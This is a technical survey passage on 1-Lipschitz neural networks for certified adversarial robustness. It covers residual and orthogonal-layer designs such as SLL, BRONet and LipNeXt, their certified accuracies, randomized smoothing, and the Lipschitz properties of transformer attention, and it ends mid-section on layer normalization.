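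We can see why this choice works by setting all the q's to 1. The left side of the condition is the sum of sᵢsⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ) over all pairs of units. Since |sᵢsⱼ| is at most (sᵢ² + sⱼ²)/2, each term is at most |wᵢ · wⱼ| · (sᵢ² + sⱼ²)/2. Adding up these bounds and collecting the terms for each unit gives the right side.

For example, let W have the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). CPL sets both t's to 9, the square of the spectral norm. Where both units are on, it multiplies the first coordinate by −1 and the second by 1 − 2/9 ≈ 0.78. SLL sets t₁ = 9 and t₂ = 1, so it multiplies both coordinates by −1. SLL also doesn't need power iteration, which can underestimate the spectral norm.

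The proof for SLL requires an activation that acts on one number at a time with a slope between 0 and 1, so GroupSort cannot replace ReLU inside the block. Outside classification, *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) uses SLL to represent the distance from any point to the surface of a shape. The network first pads the point's coordinates with zeros to match the layer's width.

### Deeper branches

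The branch of an SLL block has only one layer of activations, often fewer than the branch of an ordinary ResNet. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) extended the construction to branches with any number of inner layers and to any chosen Lipschitz constant.

Juston and colleagues start from LipSDP's condition, under which the block meets its Lipschitz bound if a certain large matrix M has no negative eigenvalues. They generate weights that always satisfy this condition, while LipSDP checks it for existing weights.

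The method resembles completing the square. For numbers a, b and c with a above zero,

ax² + 2bxy + cy² = a(x + (b/a)y)² + (c − b²/a)y².

This is never negative if c is at least b²/a, so we can pick any positive a and any b, and then any c that is large enough. The LDLᵀ decomposition does the same with matrices in place of numbers, writing M as the product of a triangular matrix L, a block-diagonal matrix D, and the transpose of L. M has no negative eigenvalues exactly when none of the blocks of D do. We can then choose the weights layer by layer so that no block has a negative eigenvalue.

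This construction can produce every set of weights that LipSDP could certify for the same architecture, apart from degenerate cases. On 121 tabular datasets from the UCI collection, Juston and colleagues report accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL. Whether the gain carries over to large image networks is an open question, since the decompositions require much more computation as the matrices grow.

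Bounding several layers together also allows some of them to expand distances. *Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) alternates steps that may expand distances with steps that contract them. If the expanding steps run for a time t₁ at a rate of at most L, and the contracting steps run for a time t₂ at a rate of at least μ, distances are multiplied by at most exp(Lt₁ − μt₂), so the combination is 1-Lipschitz if μt₂ ≥ Lt₁. The contracting steps need a function that curves upward everywhere, since a flat region would not pull points together.

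### Which functions these networks can approximate

Meunier and colleagues left open which 1-Lipschitz functions their layers can represent. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb answered much of this question in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* by proving that residual networks made of such downhill steps, with ReLU activations, can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set of inputs.

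The proof uses the fold. A block can compute MaxMin, so a network can take the maximum or minimum of two functions it already represents, and the restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem then applies as it does for GroupSort. Murari and colleagues also give a direct construction, in which they write a piecewise linear function as a maximum of minima and the network computes it exactly.

Their first theorem allows any width and depth, but it does not limit the norm of the linear map that carries the input into the first block. That map may have to compute many linear functions of the input, and stacking m of them can raise its spectral norm to √m. The theorem covers only the networks that happen to be 1-Lipschitz as a whole. In practice, people limit the first map's norm to 1 to make the certificate valid, but the theorem does not show that networks with this limit can still approximate all the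 same functions. Murari and colleagues suggest leaving the map free and penalizing slopes above 1 during training, but a penalty at sampled points cannot provide a certificate.

A second theorem removes this problem and shows that a fixed width of d + 3 hidden values is enough for d inputs. The network stores a copy of the input in d of these values and uses the other three for calculation. It computes one linear piece at a time from the stored copy, compares it with the minimum so far, and keeps a running maximum of the finished minima. However, its depth grows with the number of pieces and has no fixed limit.

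This architecture needs extra linear maps between the blocks. These maps can expand Euclidean distances, but the network is still 1-Lipschitz by construction. Murari and colleagues split the hidden values into four groups (the three working values and the stored copy) and constrain the maps so that no group changes by more than the input does. The output combines the groups with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

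In the proof of this second theorem, the residual blocks only apply MaxMin to two values. So the theorem shows that residual ReLU blocks are expressive enough, but it gives little information about what training finds or how efficiently larger blocks could represent the same function.

Both theorems cover only a single output, which is enough for a classifier with two classes but not for one that outputs ten scores. Murari and colleagues show that related networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, but those networks need not be 1-Lipschitz themselves, so they lack the guarantee. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues still describe the general case as unknown.

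### Bounding distances from below

CPL can map different inputs to the same output, as −|x| does with 3 and −3. Behrmann and colleagues' invertible residual networks prevent this by keeping the residual branch's Lipschitz constant K below 1, so each block multiplies the distance between two inputs by a factor between 1 − K and 1 + K.

We can recover x from y = x + g(x) by starting with the guess y and repeatedly replacing the guess with y − g(guess). Each round multiplies the error by at most K. If g(x) = 0.5x and y = 3, the first four guesses are 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875, which approach the answer, 2.

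These blocks can expand distances, but dividing their output by 1 + K makes them 1-Lipschitz and turns them into weighted averages of the kind described above. Conversely, an averaging block that gives more than half the weight to the skip connection is an invertible block multiplied by a constant, so it cannot map two different inputs to the same output.

Kuehn, Kuntz and Wöhrer (2026) show in *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* that this limits which functions a network can represent. A critical point is where a function's gradient is zero, such as the top of a hill or the bottom of a bowl. If the branch is too small relative to the skip connection, and the hidden layers are no wider than the input, the network cannot have a critical point, however deep it is. This is because any small change to a block's input changes its output, and the same is true of a chain of such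 blocks.

A network without critical points cannot approximate even the bowl x₁² + x₂² to arbitrary accuracy, so the restriction affects more than a single point. Suppose one class fills a disk and another surrounds it. The score for the inner class should peak inside the disk, but a peak is a critical point. The high-scoring region must instead extend outward through the surrounding class. Kuehn and colleagues call this extension a tunnel, and the network mislabels every point of the outer class inside it.

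In experiments, a ResNet with two units per layer typically avoided the tunnel with standard weight initialization, but the tunnel appeared after training with smaller initial weights. Making the branch much larger than the skip connection causes the same problem, because the network then behaves like a plain chain of equally narrow layers.

Their proofs assume smooth, bounded activations, so they don't cover ReLU directly. The restriction also disappears when the hidden layers are wider than the input. Padding the input with zeros, as CPL and SLL networks commonly do, therefore removes the restriction as well as making the dimensions match. Murari and colleagues' networks, with d + 3 hidden values, are also wider than their input.

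### Two-sided bounds in uncertainty estimation

Several methods for estimating a network's uncertainty rely on the lower bound. Their last layer assigns high uncertainty to inputs whose internal features lie far from those of the training data. This fails if the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one. To prevent that, the methods limit the spectral norms in the residual branches, and the papers proposing them cite the two-sided bound as justification.

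Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that the argument does not apply to the networks people use in practice. Image networks reduce the number of values as data passes through them, and no function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one can satisfy a two-sided bound. Most of these methods also work better with branch constants above 1, where the lower bound no longer holds even for a single block.

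If a network has fewer outputs than inputs, it is easy to construct a distant image with nearly the same features as a given one. At any image, there are directions in which the features do not change to first order. Taking many tiny steps of length ε along such directions, for a total distance of C, changes the features by an amount proportional to only C · ε.

The methods nevertheless perform well in practice, and Smith and colleagues offer a different explanation. Under certain conditions, residual blocks preserve the differences between blurred versions of two images, and these differences survive when the network shrinks the images. The proof requires the difference between the images to consist mostly of coarse detail, both at the input and at the later stages where the shrinking occurs. Smith and colleagues could not prove that this holds at the later stages.

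### Certified accuracy

CPL's certified accuracy was competitive when it appeared. At radius 36/255 on CIFAR-10, the smallest of Meunier and colleagues' four networks reached 62.3% and the largest 64.4%. Two types of orthogonal layer, Cayley layers and skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC), reached 61.4% and 62.7%. The largest CPL network took more than seven times as long to train as the smallest, and on CIFAR-100 it reached 33.4%, a point below SOC. Networks with up to 1,000 CPL layers also remained trainable without normalization.

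Under attack, CPL did much better than its certificates suggest. At a radius of 0.8 on CIFAR-10, its smallest network was over ten percentage points more accurate than a 10-layer SOC network. Meunier and colleagues think the gap may come from the shrinking described above, which makes the network more robust than a bound of 1 can show.

SLL then achieved higher certified accuracy, but with a very large network. The table compares results, in percent, at radius 36/255. The figures come from Hu and colleagues, except for CPL's CIFAR-100 result, which Meunier and colleagues reported.

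| Network | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-100, certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPL, largest | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 33.4 |
| SLL, largest | 236 | 73.3 | 65.8 | 36.5 |
| LiResNet, 6 blocks | 5 | 78.7 | 64.4 | 36.3 |
| LiResNet, 12 blocks | 49 | 81.3 | 66.9 | 38.3 |
| 12-block LiResNet with SLL layers | not reported | not reported | 59.5 | 30.2 |

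The last row tests how much the SLL layer itself contributes. Hu and colleagues noticed that most of the parameters in the largest SLL network were in its many wide dense layers. When they put SLL layers into their own 12-block architecture instead, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 59.5%, more than seven points below the LiResNet. They concluded that SLL's lead came mainly from the network's size, not from how SLL bounds the residual block.

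The swap may be somewhat unfair to SLL, because Hu and colleagues had designed the architecture around their own blocks. But a gap of seven to eight points on both datasets is large, and the 5-million-parameter LiResNet nearly matched an SLL network more than 40 times its size. The comparison between SLL and CPL is less clear, because at equal size SLL's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.4 points higher but its standard accuracy was 5.2 points lower. In October 2023, Araujo and colleagues also announced that an implementation error had made the results in their original paper inaccurate, and the SLL figures in the second row may predate the correction.

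The residual form can still be useful. Brau and colleagues report that skip connections improved performance in Prach, Brau and others' 2024 comparison of 1-Lipschitz layers. The LiResNets in the table also have skip connections.

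## LipNeXt: orthogonal layers at a billion parameters

The largest LipNeXt network has two billion parameters, about 20 times as many as a large LiResNet. Its blocks have no skip connections and are built from orthogonal layers, which preserve distances exactly. Skip connections make deep networks easier to train partly because the gradient can travel back along them without shrinking. Orthogonal layers also pass the gradient back without shrinking it, so LipNeXt can omit skip connections.

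### Why orthogonal layers make the product bound tight

The product bound overestimates the true Lipschitz constant when successive layers stretch different directions most. An orthogonal matrix preserves every length, so it stretches no direction more than another. A chain of orthogonal matrices also preserves every length, so the product bound equals the true constant at any depth. A spectral norm of 1 would not be enough to ensure this, because the smaller singular values could still shrink distances.

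MaxMin and the absolute value only swap values or flip signs, so placing them between orthogonal layers doesn't shorten the gradient. If the weight vectors in the last layer also have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the gap between any two scores changes at a rate of exactly √2 in its steepest direction, at almost every input. The certified radius m/√2 is calculated from this rate, but it can be smaller than the distance to the decision boundary because the steepest direction changes from input to input.

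### Three ways to keep a matrix orthogonal

An ordinary training step adds a correction to the weights, and the sum is generally no longer orthogonal. Brau and colleagues group the remedies by whether they act in the loss, the network or the optimizer.

Parseval networks, which date from 2017, add a penalty to the loss:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm and β sets the strength. The penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. With the right step size, gradient descent on the penalty alone is the same as Björck orthonormalization. But there is only time for a few such steps after each weight update, so the matrices end up close to orthogonal without a guarantee. If each of 32 layers had a largest singular value of 1.01, the product bound would be 1.37, and a certificate that assumed 1 would be invalid.

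A parameterization lets training adjust a free matrix V and computes an orthogonal W from it. Two common formulas start from A = V − Vᵀ, a matrix whose transpose is −A:

- Cayley transform: W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹
- Matrix exponential: W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The exponential is orthogonal because the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), its inverse. In two dimensions, A has a single free number a, and both formulas produce rotations. For a = 1, the exponential rotates the plane by 1 radian (57 degrees), and the Cayley transform rotates it by 90 degrees in the opposite direction.

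Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, used a third formula, the block reflector, in a network called BRONet:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix flips every direction that V's columns span and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. If V is the single column (1, −1), W swaps the two coordinates. A square V would usually span every direction, making W equal to −I whatever the weights were, so BRONet gives V half as many columns as rows. One such layer can only reflect, so rotating the plane by 30 degrees takes two in sequence.

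The block reflector is also a residual block, since it outputs x plus a linear branch. As in a LiResNet, the skip connection and the branch combine into a single matrix, which here is exactly orthogonal.

BRONet uses a Fourier transform to turn a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each spatial frequency. The convolution is orthogonal if all of these matrices are. The transforms need complex numbers, which take extra memory and computation. Skew orthogonal convolutions instead use the exponential series and cut it off after a few terms. Lai and colleagues warn that the cutoff can produce layers that are not quite 1-Lipschitz.

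With any parameterization, every training step has to evaluate the formula and compute gradients through it. The third approach moves this work into the optimizer. Training starts from an orthogonal W and multiplies it by a small rotation at each step. If G is the ordinary gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate, then

W_new = W · exp(−ηA), with A = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2.

The transpose of A is −A, so the exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with W. The network itself only has to multiply by W.

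Computing a matrix exponential at every step would be slow, so *LipNeXt* approximates it. Large networks need small learning rates, which keep each update small. If the update's Frobenius norm is below 0.05, the optimizer keeps only the first three terms of the exponential's power series. In two dimensions, an update of that size stretches lengths by about two parts in ten million. After 10,000 such steps the error in length would be about 0.2%, so the optimizer resets all singular values to 1 after each pass through the training data.

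The optimizer also regularly returns to an earlier matrix and applies only half of the updates made since then, which stabilizes training. Leaving out either technique lowered certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by just under one percentage point.

### Inside a LipNeXt block

The input to a block is a grid of positions, each holding a list of values called channels. The block computes

β-Abs(M · Rᵀ · shift(R · (X + p)) + b),

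where R and M are orthogonal matrices that act on the channels at each position.

1. Add the positional offsets p, which training adjusts. They are the same for every image, so they cancel when we subtract one image's values from another's.
2. Multiply the channels at each position by R. Being orthogonal, R preserves distances.
3. Shift some channels by one position. A sixteenth of the channels move up, a sixteenth down, a sixteenth left and a sixteenth right, and the rest stay in place. Values that leave one edge of the grid re-enter at the opposite edge, so this step only rearranges numbers and preserves distances.
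4. Multiply by Rᵀ, which undoes the first rotation. Without the shift, steps 2 and 4 would cancel. With it, each block can choose which combinations of channels to move.
5. Multiply by M, which is also orthogonal, and add the offsets b, which cancel.
6. Apply β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. The absolute value never increases the difference between two numbers.

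Every step is 1-Lipschitz, so the block is too. Only the last step can bring two inputs closer together.

No step adds the block's input to its output. In the code in the appendix of *LipNeXt*, the function returns the result of β-Abs directly, and the only additions are the two sets of offsets. Adding a skip connection to every block would raise the guaranteed bound from 1 to 2 for each block, and to 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, for 32 blocks.

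After the last block, the network reduces each channel to its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all positions. The norms of two vectors can't differ by more than the distance between the vectors, so this pooling step is 1-Lipschitz. It also preserves the gradient's norm during backpropagation, unlike averaging.

### From MaxMin to β-Abs

With β = 0.5, β-Abs matches MaxMin up to a 45-degree rotation of each pair of channels. Take the pair (2, 5):

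1. Rotating by 45 degrees gives (2 − 5, 2 + 5)/√2 = (−3, 7)/√2.
2. Taking the absolute value of the first number gives (3, 7)/√2.
3. Rotating back gives ((3 + 7)/2, (7 − 3)/2) = (5, 2), the sorted pair.

The network's orthogonal matrices can absorb these rotations. Unlike MaxMin, β-Abs can also be more or less linear, depending on β. On CIFAR-10, certified robust accuracy was 72.7% with MaxMin, 72.9% with β = 0.5, 73.2% with β = 0.75 and 72.5% with β = 1. Some of these gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance.

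### Why the network shifts instead of convolving

Many efficient image networks apply a separate small filter to each channel. If such a filter has to preserve distances, it can do almost nothing. For example, on a one-dimensional image, the filter (0.6, 0.8) turns a single pixel with value 1 into (0.6, 0.8), which still has length 1. But it turns two neighboring pixels with value 1 into (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), whose squared length is 2.96 instead of 2.

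The same happens with any filter that has two or more nonzero weights. Let s be the distance between its first and last nonzero weights, and set two pixels that are s apart to 1. Each pixel produces a copy of the filter, and the copies overlap only where the last weight of one meets the first weight of the other. If the filter preserves the length of a single pixel, the squared length of the result is

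2 + 2 · (first weight) · (last weight),

which cannot equal 2. Only one nonzero weight is possible, and it must be 1 or −1. The filter then just shifts the image, possibly flipping its sign.

This argument also works in two dimensions if the image is large enough that the copies do not wrap around the edge and meet again. *LipNeXt* states the theorem without that condition, but the theorem fails on a ring of three pixels, where the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves all distances. This exception does not affect images of ordinary size.

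Convolutions that mix channels have more freedom, as BRONet's layers show. Steps 2 to 4 of the LipNeXt block amount to such a convolution, because each output combines values from five positions in a plus shape. The block thus achieves the effect of an orthogonal convolution with two matrix multiplications and a rearrangement.

Without the shift, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting all the channels also reduced accuracy, to 67.4%, perhaps because no channel then preserves the original positions of its values.

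### Certified accuracy

The first table compares the certified robust accuracy, in percent, of networks trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images, at three Euclidean radii. AOL is a 2022 design whose layers are almost orthogonal.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Ordinary accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
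| BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

At about the same size as BRONet, LipNeXt had certified accuracy 0.6 points higher at the usual radius and 3.4 points higher at the largest. When trained with generated images, a LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters reached 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 and 92.7% ordinary accuracy, compared with 78.3% and 87.2% for BRONet.

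On ImageNet, *LipNeXt* also reports results at radius 1, a customary radius for randomized smoothing, and uses a separately trained network for each radius. The table shows certified robust accuracy in percent, with ordinary accuracy in parentheses.

| Network | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiResNet | none | 35.0 (45.6) | 14.2 (18.8) |
| BRONet | none | 37.6 (49.3) | not reported |
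| BRONet | 2 million | 40.7 (52.3) | not reported |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion parameters | none | 40.3 (55.9) | 21.1 (40.2) |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | none | 41.2 (57.0) | 22.4 (41.0) |

At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt network's certified accuracy was eight points higher than LiResNet's. At radius 36/255, it was only half a point higher than the better BRONet's, although LipNeXt had 23 times as many parameters. LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy was 4.7 points higher than that BRONet's, so most of the improvement was in predictions that it could not certify at that radius.

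LipNeXt trains at a reasonable speed despite its size. On a machine with eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter network and 10.5 minutes for BRONet. LipNeXt can train with 16-bit numbers, while LiResNet occasionally overflowed at that precision. However, with 16-bit numbers, LipNeXt's guarantee depends on rounding errors throughout the network.

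LipNeXt is the newest Lipschitz architecture in Brau and colleagues' tutorial. They call it an open question whether an optimizer could keep convolutional filters orthogonal directly, without using shifts.

### What size contributes

*LipNeXt* tests the effect of network size on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at radius 1. The next table shows certified robust accuracy in percent as the network gets wider (more channels) or deeper (more blocks).

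| Parameters | Wider, with 32 blocks | Deeper, with 2,048 channels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 million | 22.9 (1,024 channels) | 22.4 (8 blocks) |
| 128 million | 24.5 (1,456 channels) | 24.7 (16 blocks) |
| 256 million | 26.2 (2,048 channels) | 26.2 (32 blocks) |
| 512 million | 28.2 (2,896 channels) | 26.9 (64 blocks) |
| 1 billion | 30.0 (4,096 channels) | 26.8 (128 blocks) |

Each doubling of the parameters through extra width added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of leveling off. At that rate, another ten points would require a network about 50 times larger. Extra depth stopped helping beyond 64 blocks, but the figure for 128 blocks is uncertain. *LipNeXt* lists the same 128-block network at 28.9% in a separate comparison of networks with a billion parameters, where 32 blocks did best.

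Size alone does not explain LipNeXt's results. On Tiny ImageNet, an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters reached 23.2% at radius 36/255, while a LipNeXt network with 64 million reached 32.0%.

### What the loss and the layers contribute

BRONet combined a new orthogonal layer, built from block reflectors, with a new loss and a new pooling step. Lai and colleagues added these changes to a LiResNet one at a time on ImageNet. Certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose from 35.3% to 36.6% with the loss, to 37.1% with the pooling and to 37.6% with the orthogonal layers. The loss accounted for 1.3 points of the 2.3-point gain, and the orthogonal layers for 0.5.

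Their logit annealing loss is

−T · (1 − q)ᵏ · log q,

where q is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class after a fixed handicap on that class's score. T controls how sharply differences in scores turn into differences in probability, and k sets how quickly the loss fades for confident predictions. If k = 2 and q = 0.9, the middle factor is 0.01, so the image has little further influence on training. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot give every image a large margin, and this loss stops it from widening margins that are already comfortable.

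The type of layer made little difference on CIFAR-10 either. Lai and colleagues trained networks with seven kinds of convolution, using the same architecture, loss and generated images. Certified robust accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%. Block reflectors did best, but LiResNet's own convolutions, which are not exactly orthogonal, reached 78.1%. The comparison is not perfectly even, because some of the other layers needed so much memory that their networks had to be shallower.

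LipNeXt uses EMMA, the loss from the LiResNet work, so its lead over BRONet cannot come from a new loss. The main advantage of its orthogonal layers seems to be that they require little enough computation to make much larger networks practical.

### What more data contributes

Training on generated images made a larger difference than these changes to the loss and layers. On CIFAR-10, four million generated images raised BRONet's certified robust accuracy from 70.6% to 78.3%. They also made larger networks worthwhile, whereas without them, enlarging LipNeXt further raised its ordinary accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy, a sign of overfitting. On ImageNet, two million generated images improved BRONet by 3.1 points, almost as much as the 3.6-point gap between BRONet and the largest LipNeXt without generated images. *LipNeXt* reports no ImageNet network trained with generated images,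 so it is unclear how far the two gains would add up.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured the effect of data more directly. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of various sizes, training longer on the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy at 36/255. Longer training on the same data helped much less.

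That rate cannot continue for long. Adding four million generated images makes the CIFAR-10 training set about 80 times larger, or more than six doublings. BRONet gained less than eight points from them, whereas five points per doubling would have taken it above 100%. Prach and Lampert also found diminishing gains from generated images when the network size was fixed. They suggest that the images' lower quality may be part of the reason.

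### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an image, can certify much larger radii on ImageNet. If σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and p is the probability of the winning class, then

certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 · 1.28 = 0.64.

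This is also a Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues explain that the transformed probability Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any original classifier. A small shift of the image changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote much.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so a program estimates a lower limit from a finite number of votes. If all n votes agree and the permitted chance of error is 0.1%, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/n), because a smaller p would produce n identical votes less than 0.1% of the time. The radius is therefore at most 2.46σ with 1,000 votes and 3.81σ with 100,000. The guarantee can also be wrong. At a 0.1% chance of error per image, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images could produce up to 50 invalid certificates on average.

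The best results come from cleaning up each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and then applying an ordinary classifier. Both can be existing models. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 this way. LipNeXt's best figure is 41.2%, at less than a third of that radius.

Smoothing has improved since then:

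- Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier on the noise that the diffusion model handles worst, and reported the best certified accuracy so far on ImageNet.
- Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, chose the noise level separately for each image, because heavy noise allows large radii but blurs images that only light noise would leave recognizable. The guarantee remains valid if the noise level is constant within the certified radius, which a second smoothed network checks. At radius 1 on ImageNet, this improved on earlier methods by 17.1% in relative terms, for about 60% more computation per prediction.

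The main reason to prefer a Lipschitz network is still that it takes less computation than smoothing, since it needs only one run per image. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports ImageNet results for smoothing on only 250 images. For models that label every pixel, Massena and colleagues cite a smoothing method that took 1,204 seconds per image.

### Does the constraint cost accuracy?

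LipNeXt classifies 57% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 88.6% for the ordinary classifier that *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* starts from. However, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that being 1-Lipschitz does not make a network too limited to be accurate.

In their simplest argument, they take any network with Lipschitz constant L and divide all its scores by L. The resulting network is 1-Lipschitz and assigns every input the same class as before, so its accuracy and true robustness are unchanged. The constraint limits how steeply the scores can change, but not where the decision boundary can lie.

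They also prove that a 1-Lipschitz function can reproduce the predictions of practically any two-class classifier. The function outputs the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. However jagged the boundary is, this distance can't change faster than the input moves. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which requires an extremely complicated boundary.

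According to Béthune and colleagues, the low accuracy of many 1-Lipschitz networks comes partly from the loss. The usual loss for two classes turns a score f into a probability 1/(1 + exp(−τf)), where τ is 1 by default. Suppose the network gives a correctly classified image a score of 0.2. With τ = 1, the probability is only 0.55, so training continues to push the score higher. With τ = 50, the probability is 0.99995, so this image has little further effect on training and the misclassified images have more. Raising τ therefore tends to improve accuracy but reduce the certified radii. With suitable settings, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10.

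Prach and Lampert confirmed this by training a single architecture with a loss that had one adjustable setting. No value of the setting gave both high ordinary accuracy and high certified robust accuracy. One value gave 93.2% ordinary accuracy and 0% certified robust accuracy, while another gave 76.8% and 61.7%.

The reply by Béthune and colleagues therefore holds for the constraint itself, but training for large margins still lowers accuracy in practice. CIFAR-10 does not seem to force this trade-off, since most of its images lie more than 30 times the usual radius from any image of another class. Limited capacity does not explain it either, since Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks that certified nearly all the CIFAR-10 training images. These networks did much worse on new images.

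They offer an explanation based on data. Suppose each input has many large features and one tiny feature that is enough to predict the label. An ordinary classifier learns this task almost immediately by using the tiny feature. A robust classifier can't rely on that feature, because a small perturbation could erase it. It has to learn how the label depends on the combination of large features. If that relationship has no simple pattern, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

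CIFAR-10 partly shares this property. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 components and removed the 512 that vary most across the dataset, which left only 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on what remained still classified 85% of new images correctly, while a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified robust accuracy of 9%, no better than guessing.

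## Transformers: why attention has no bound, and what enforcing one costs

The image networks in the earlier sections multiply their inputs by matrices that stay fixed once training ends. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, also uses weights that it computes from the input. These input-dependent weights, not the skip connections, make a global Lipschitz bound hard to get.

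A language transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has two parts:

- Attention lets every token collect information from the other tokens.
- A small feed-forward network, typically two matrices with an activation between them, processes each token separately.

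A skip connection runs around each part, so each is the branch of a residual block. A normalization step before or after each part keeps the numbers at a steady scale.

Attention multiplies each token by three matrices to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. The score of token j for token i is qᵢ · kⱼ/√d, where d is the number of entries in a query. Softmax exponentiates token i's scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output for token i is the weighted average of all the values. Most transformers run several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel.

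### Larger inputs make attention steeper

The feed-forward part of a transformer is an ordinary chain of layers, so it has a product bound. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant in any of the usual distances.

Three tokens are enough to see why. Let each be a single number, with values x, s and −s, and set all the weights to 1. At x = 0, the first token's scores are all zero, so its output is the plain average of the three tokens, which is also zero. Now move x to 0.01 and leave the other two alone:

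| s | First token's output at x = 0.01 | Slope at x = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 67 |
| 100 | 57.5 | 6,667 |

The slope is (2s² + 1)/3, which grows without bound as s increases. In the general proof, the slope at a token equal to zero contains the variance of all the tokens, which has no upper limit. A skip connection around the attention only adds 1 to the slope, so removing the connection would still leave the slope unbounded. Kim and colleagues show that adding offsets to the queries and keys does not bound it either.

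The steep stretch is narrow, though. With s = 100, the output is already 99.3 at x = 0.05, and it can hardly rise further because nearly all the weight is on the token at 100. More generally, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) prove in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that for very large tokens, the slope stops depending on their size except in rare configurations, such as a token at exactly zero.

### A bound on a limited region

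If no token can be larger than R, attention has a Lipschitz constant, because any function with a continuous derivative has one on a closed and bounded region. Castin and colleagues show that for n tokens this constant is at most C · √n in Euclidean distance, where C depends on the weights and on R.

The factor √n arises, for example, when all n tokens put their full weight on the same token. Moving that token by 1 then moves each of the n outputs by 1, which adds up to a Euclidean distance of √n. For very long sequences, another bound is smaller. It does not depend on n, but it grows exponentially with R².

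Ordinary text stays below the worst case. In BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, Castin and colleagues found that the slope of attention on real text grew roughly as the fourth root of the text's length n, so making the text 16 times as long roughly doubled the slope. They also constructed inputs for the same networks on which the slope grew as √n, so the same increase in length quadrupled it.

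The dependence on sequence length disappears if we measure a change by the worst-affected token instead of adding up the changes in all tokens. Averaging tokens with fixed weights cannot increase this distance. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) uses this distance, measuring the change in each token by its root mean square (RMS), the vector's length divided by the square root of its number of entries.

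Emadi shows that the sensitivity of softmax depends on how evenly its weights can be split into two groups. If p is the total weight of the group that comes closest to one half, the sensitivity is 4p(1 − p) times a constant. The weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 split into two equal halves, so softmax is as sensitive with them as with four equal weights. Attention can therefore stay sensitive as it learns to concentrate on a few tokens. In three training runs of a 774-million-parameter model, the average largest weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but the median sensitivity stayed close to its maximum in every layer sampled. By the formula, a largest weight of 0.174 still guarantees at least 97% of the maximum.

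### Layer normalization limits size but adds its own steepness

Transformers don't normally feed attention inputs of unlimited size, because they normalize. Layer normalization replaces each token x with

γ · (x − mean)/√(variance + ε) + β,

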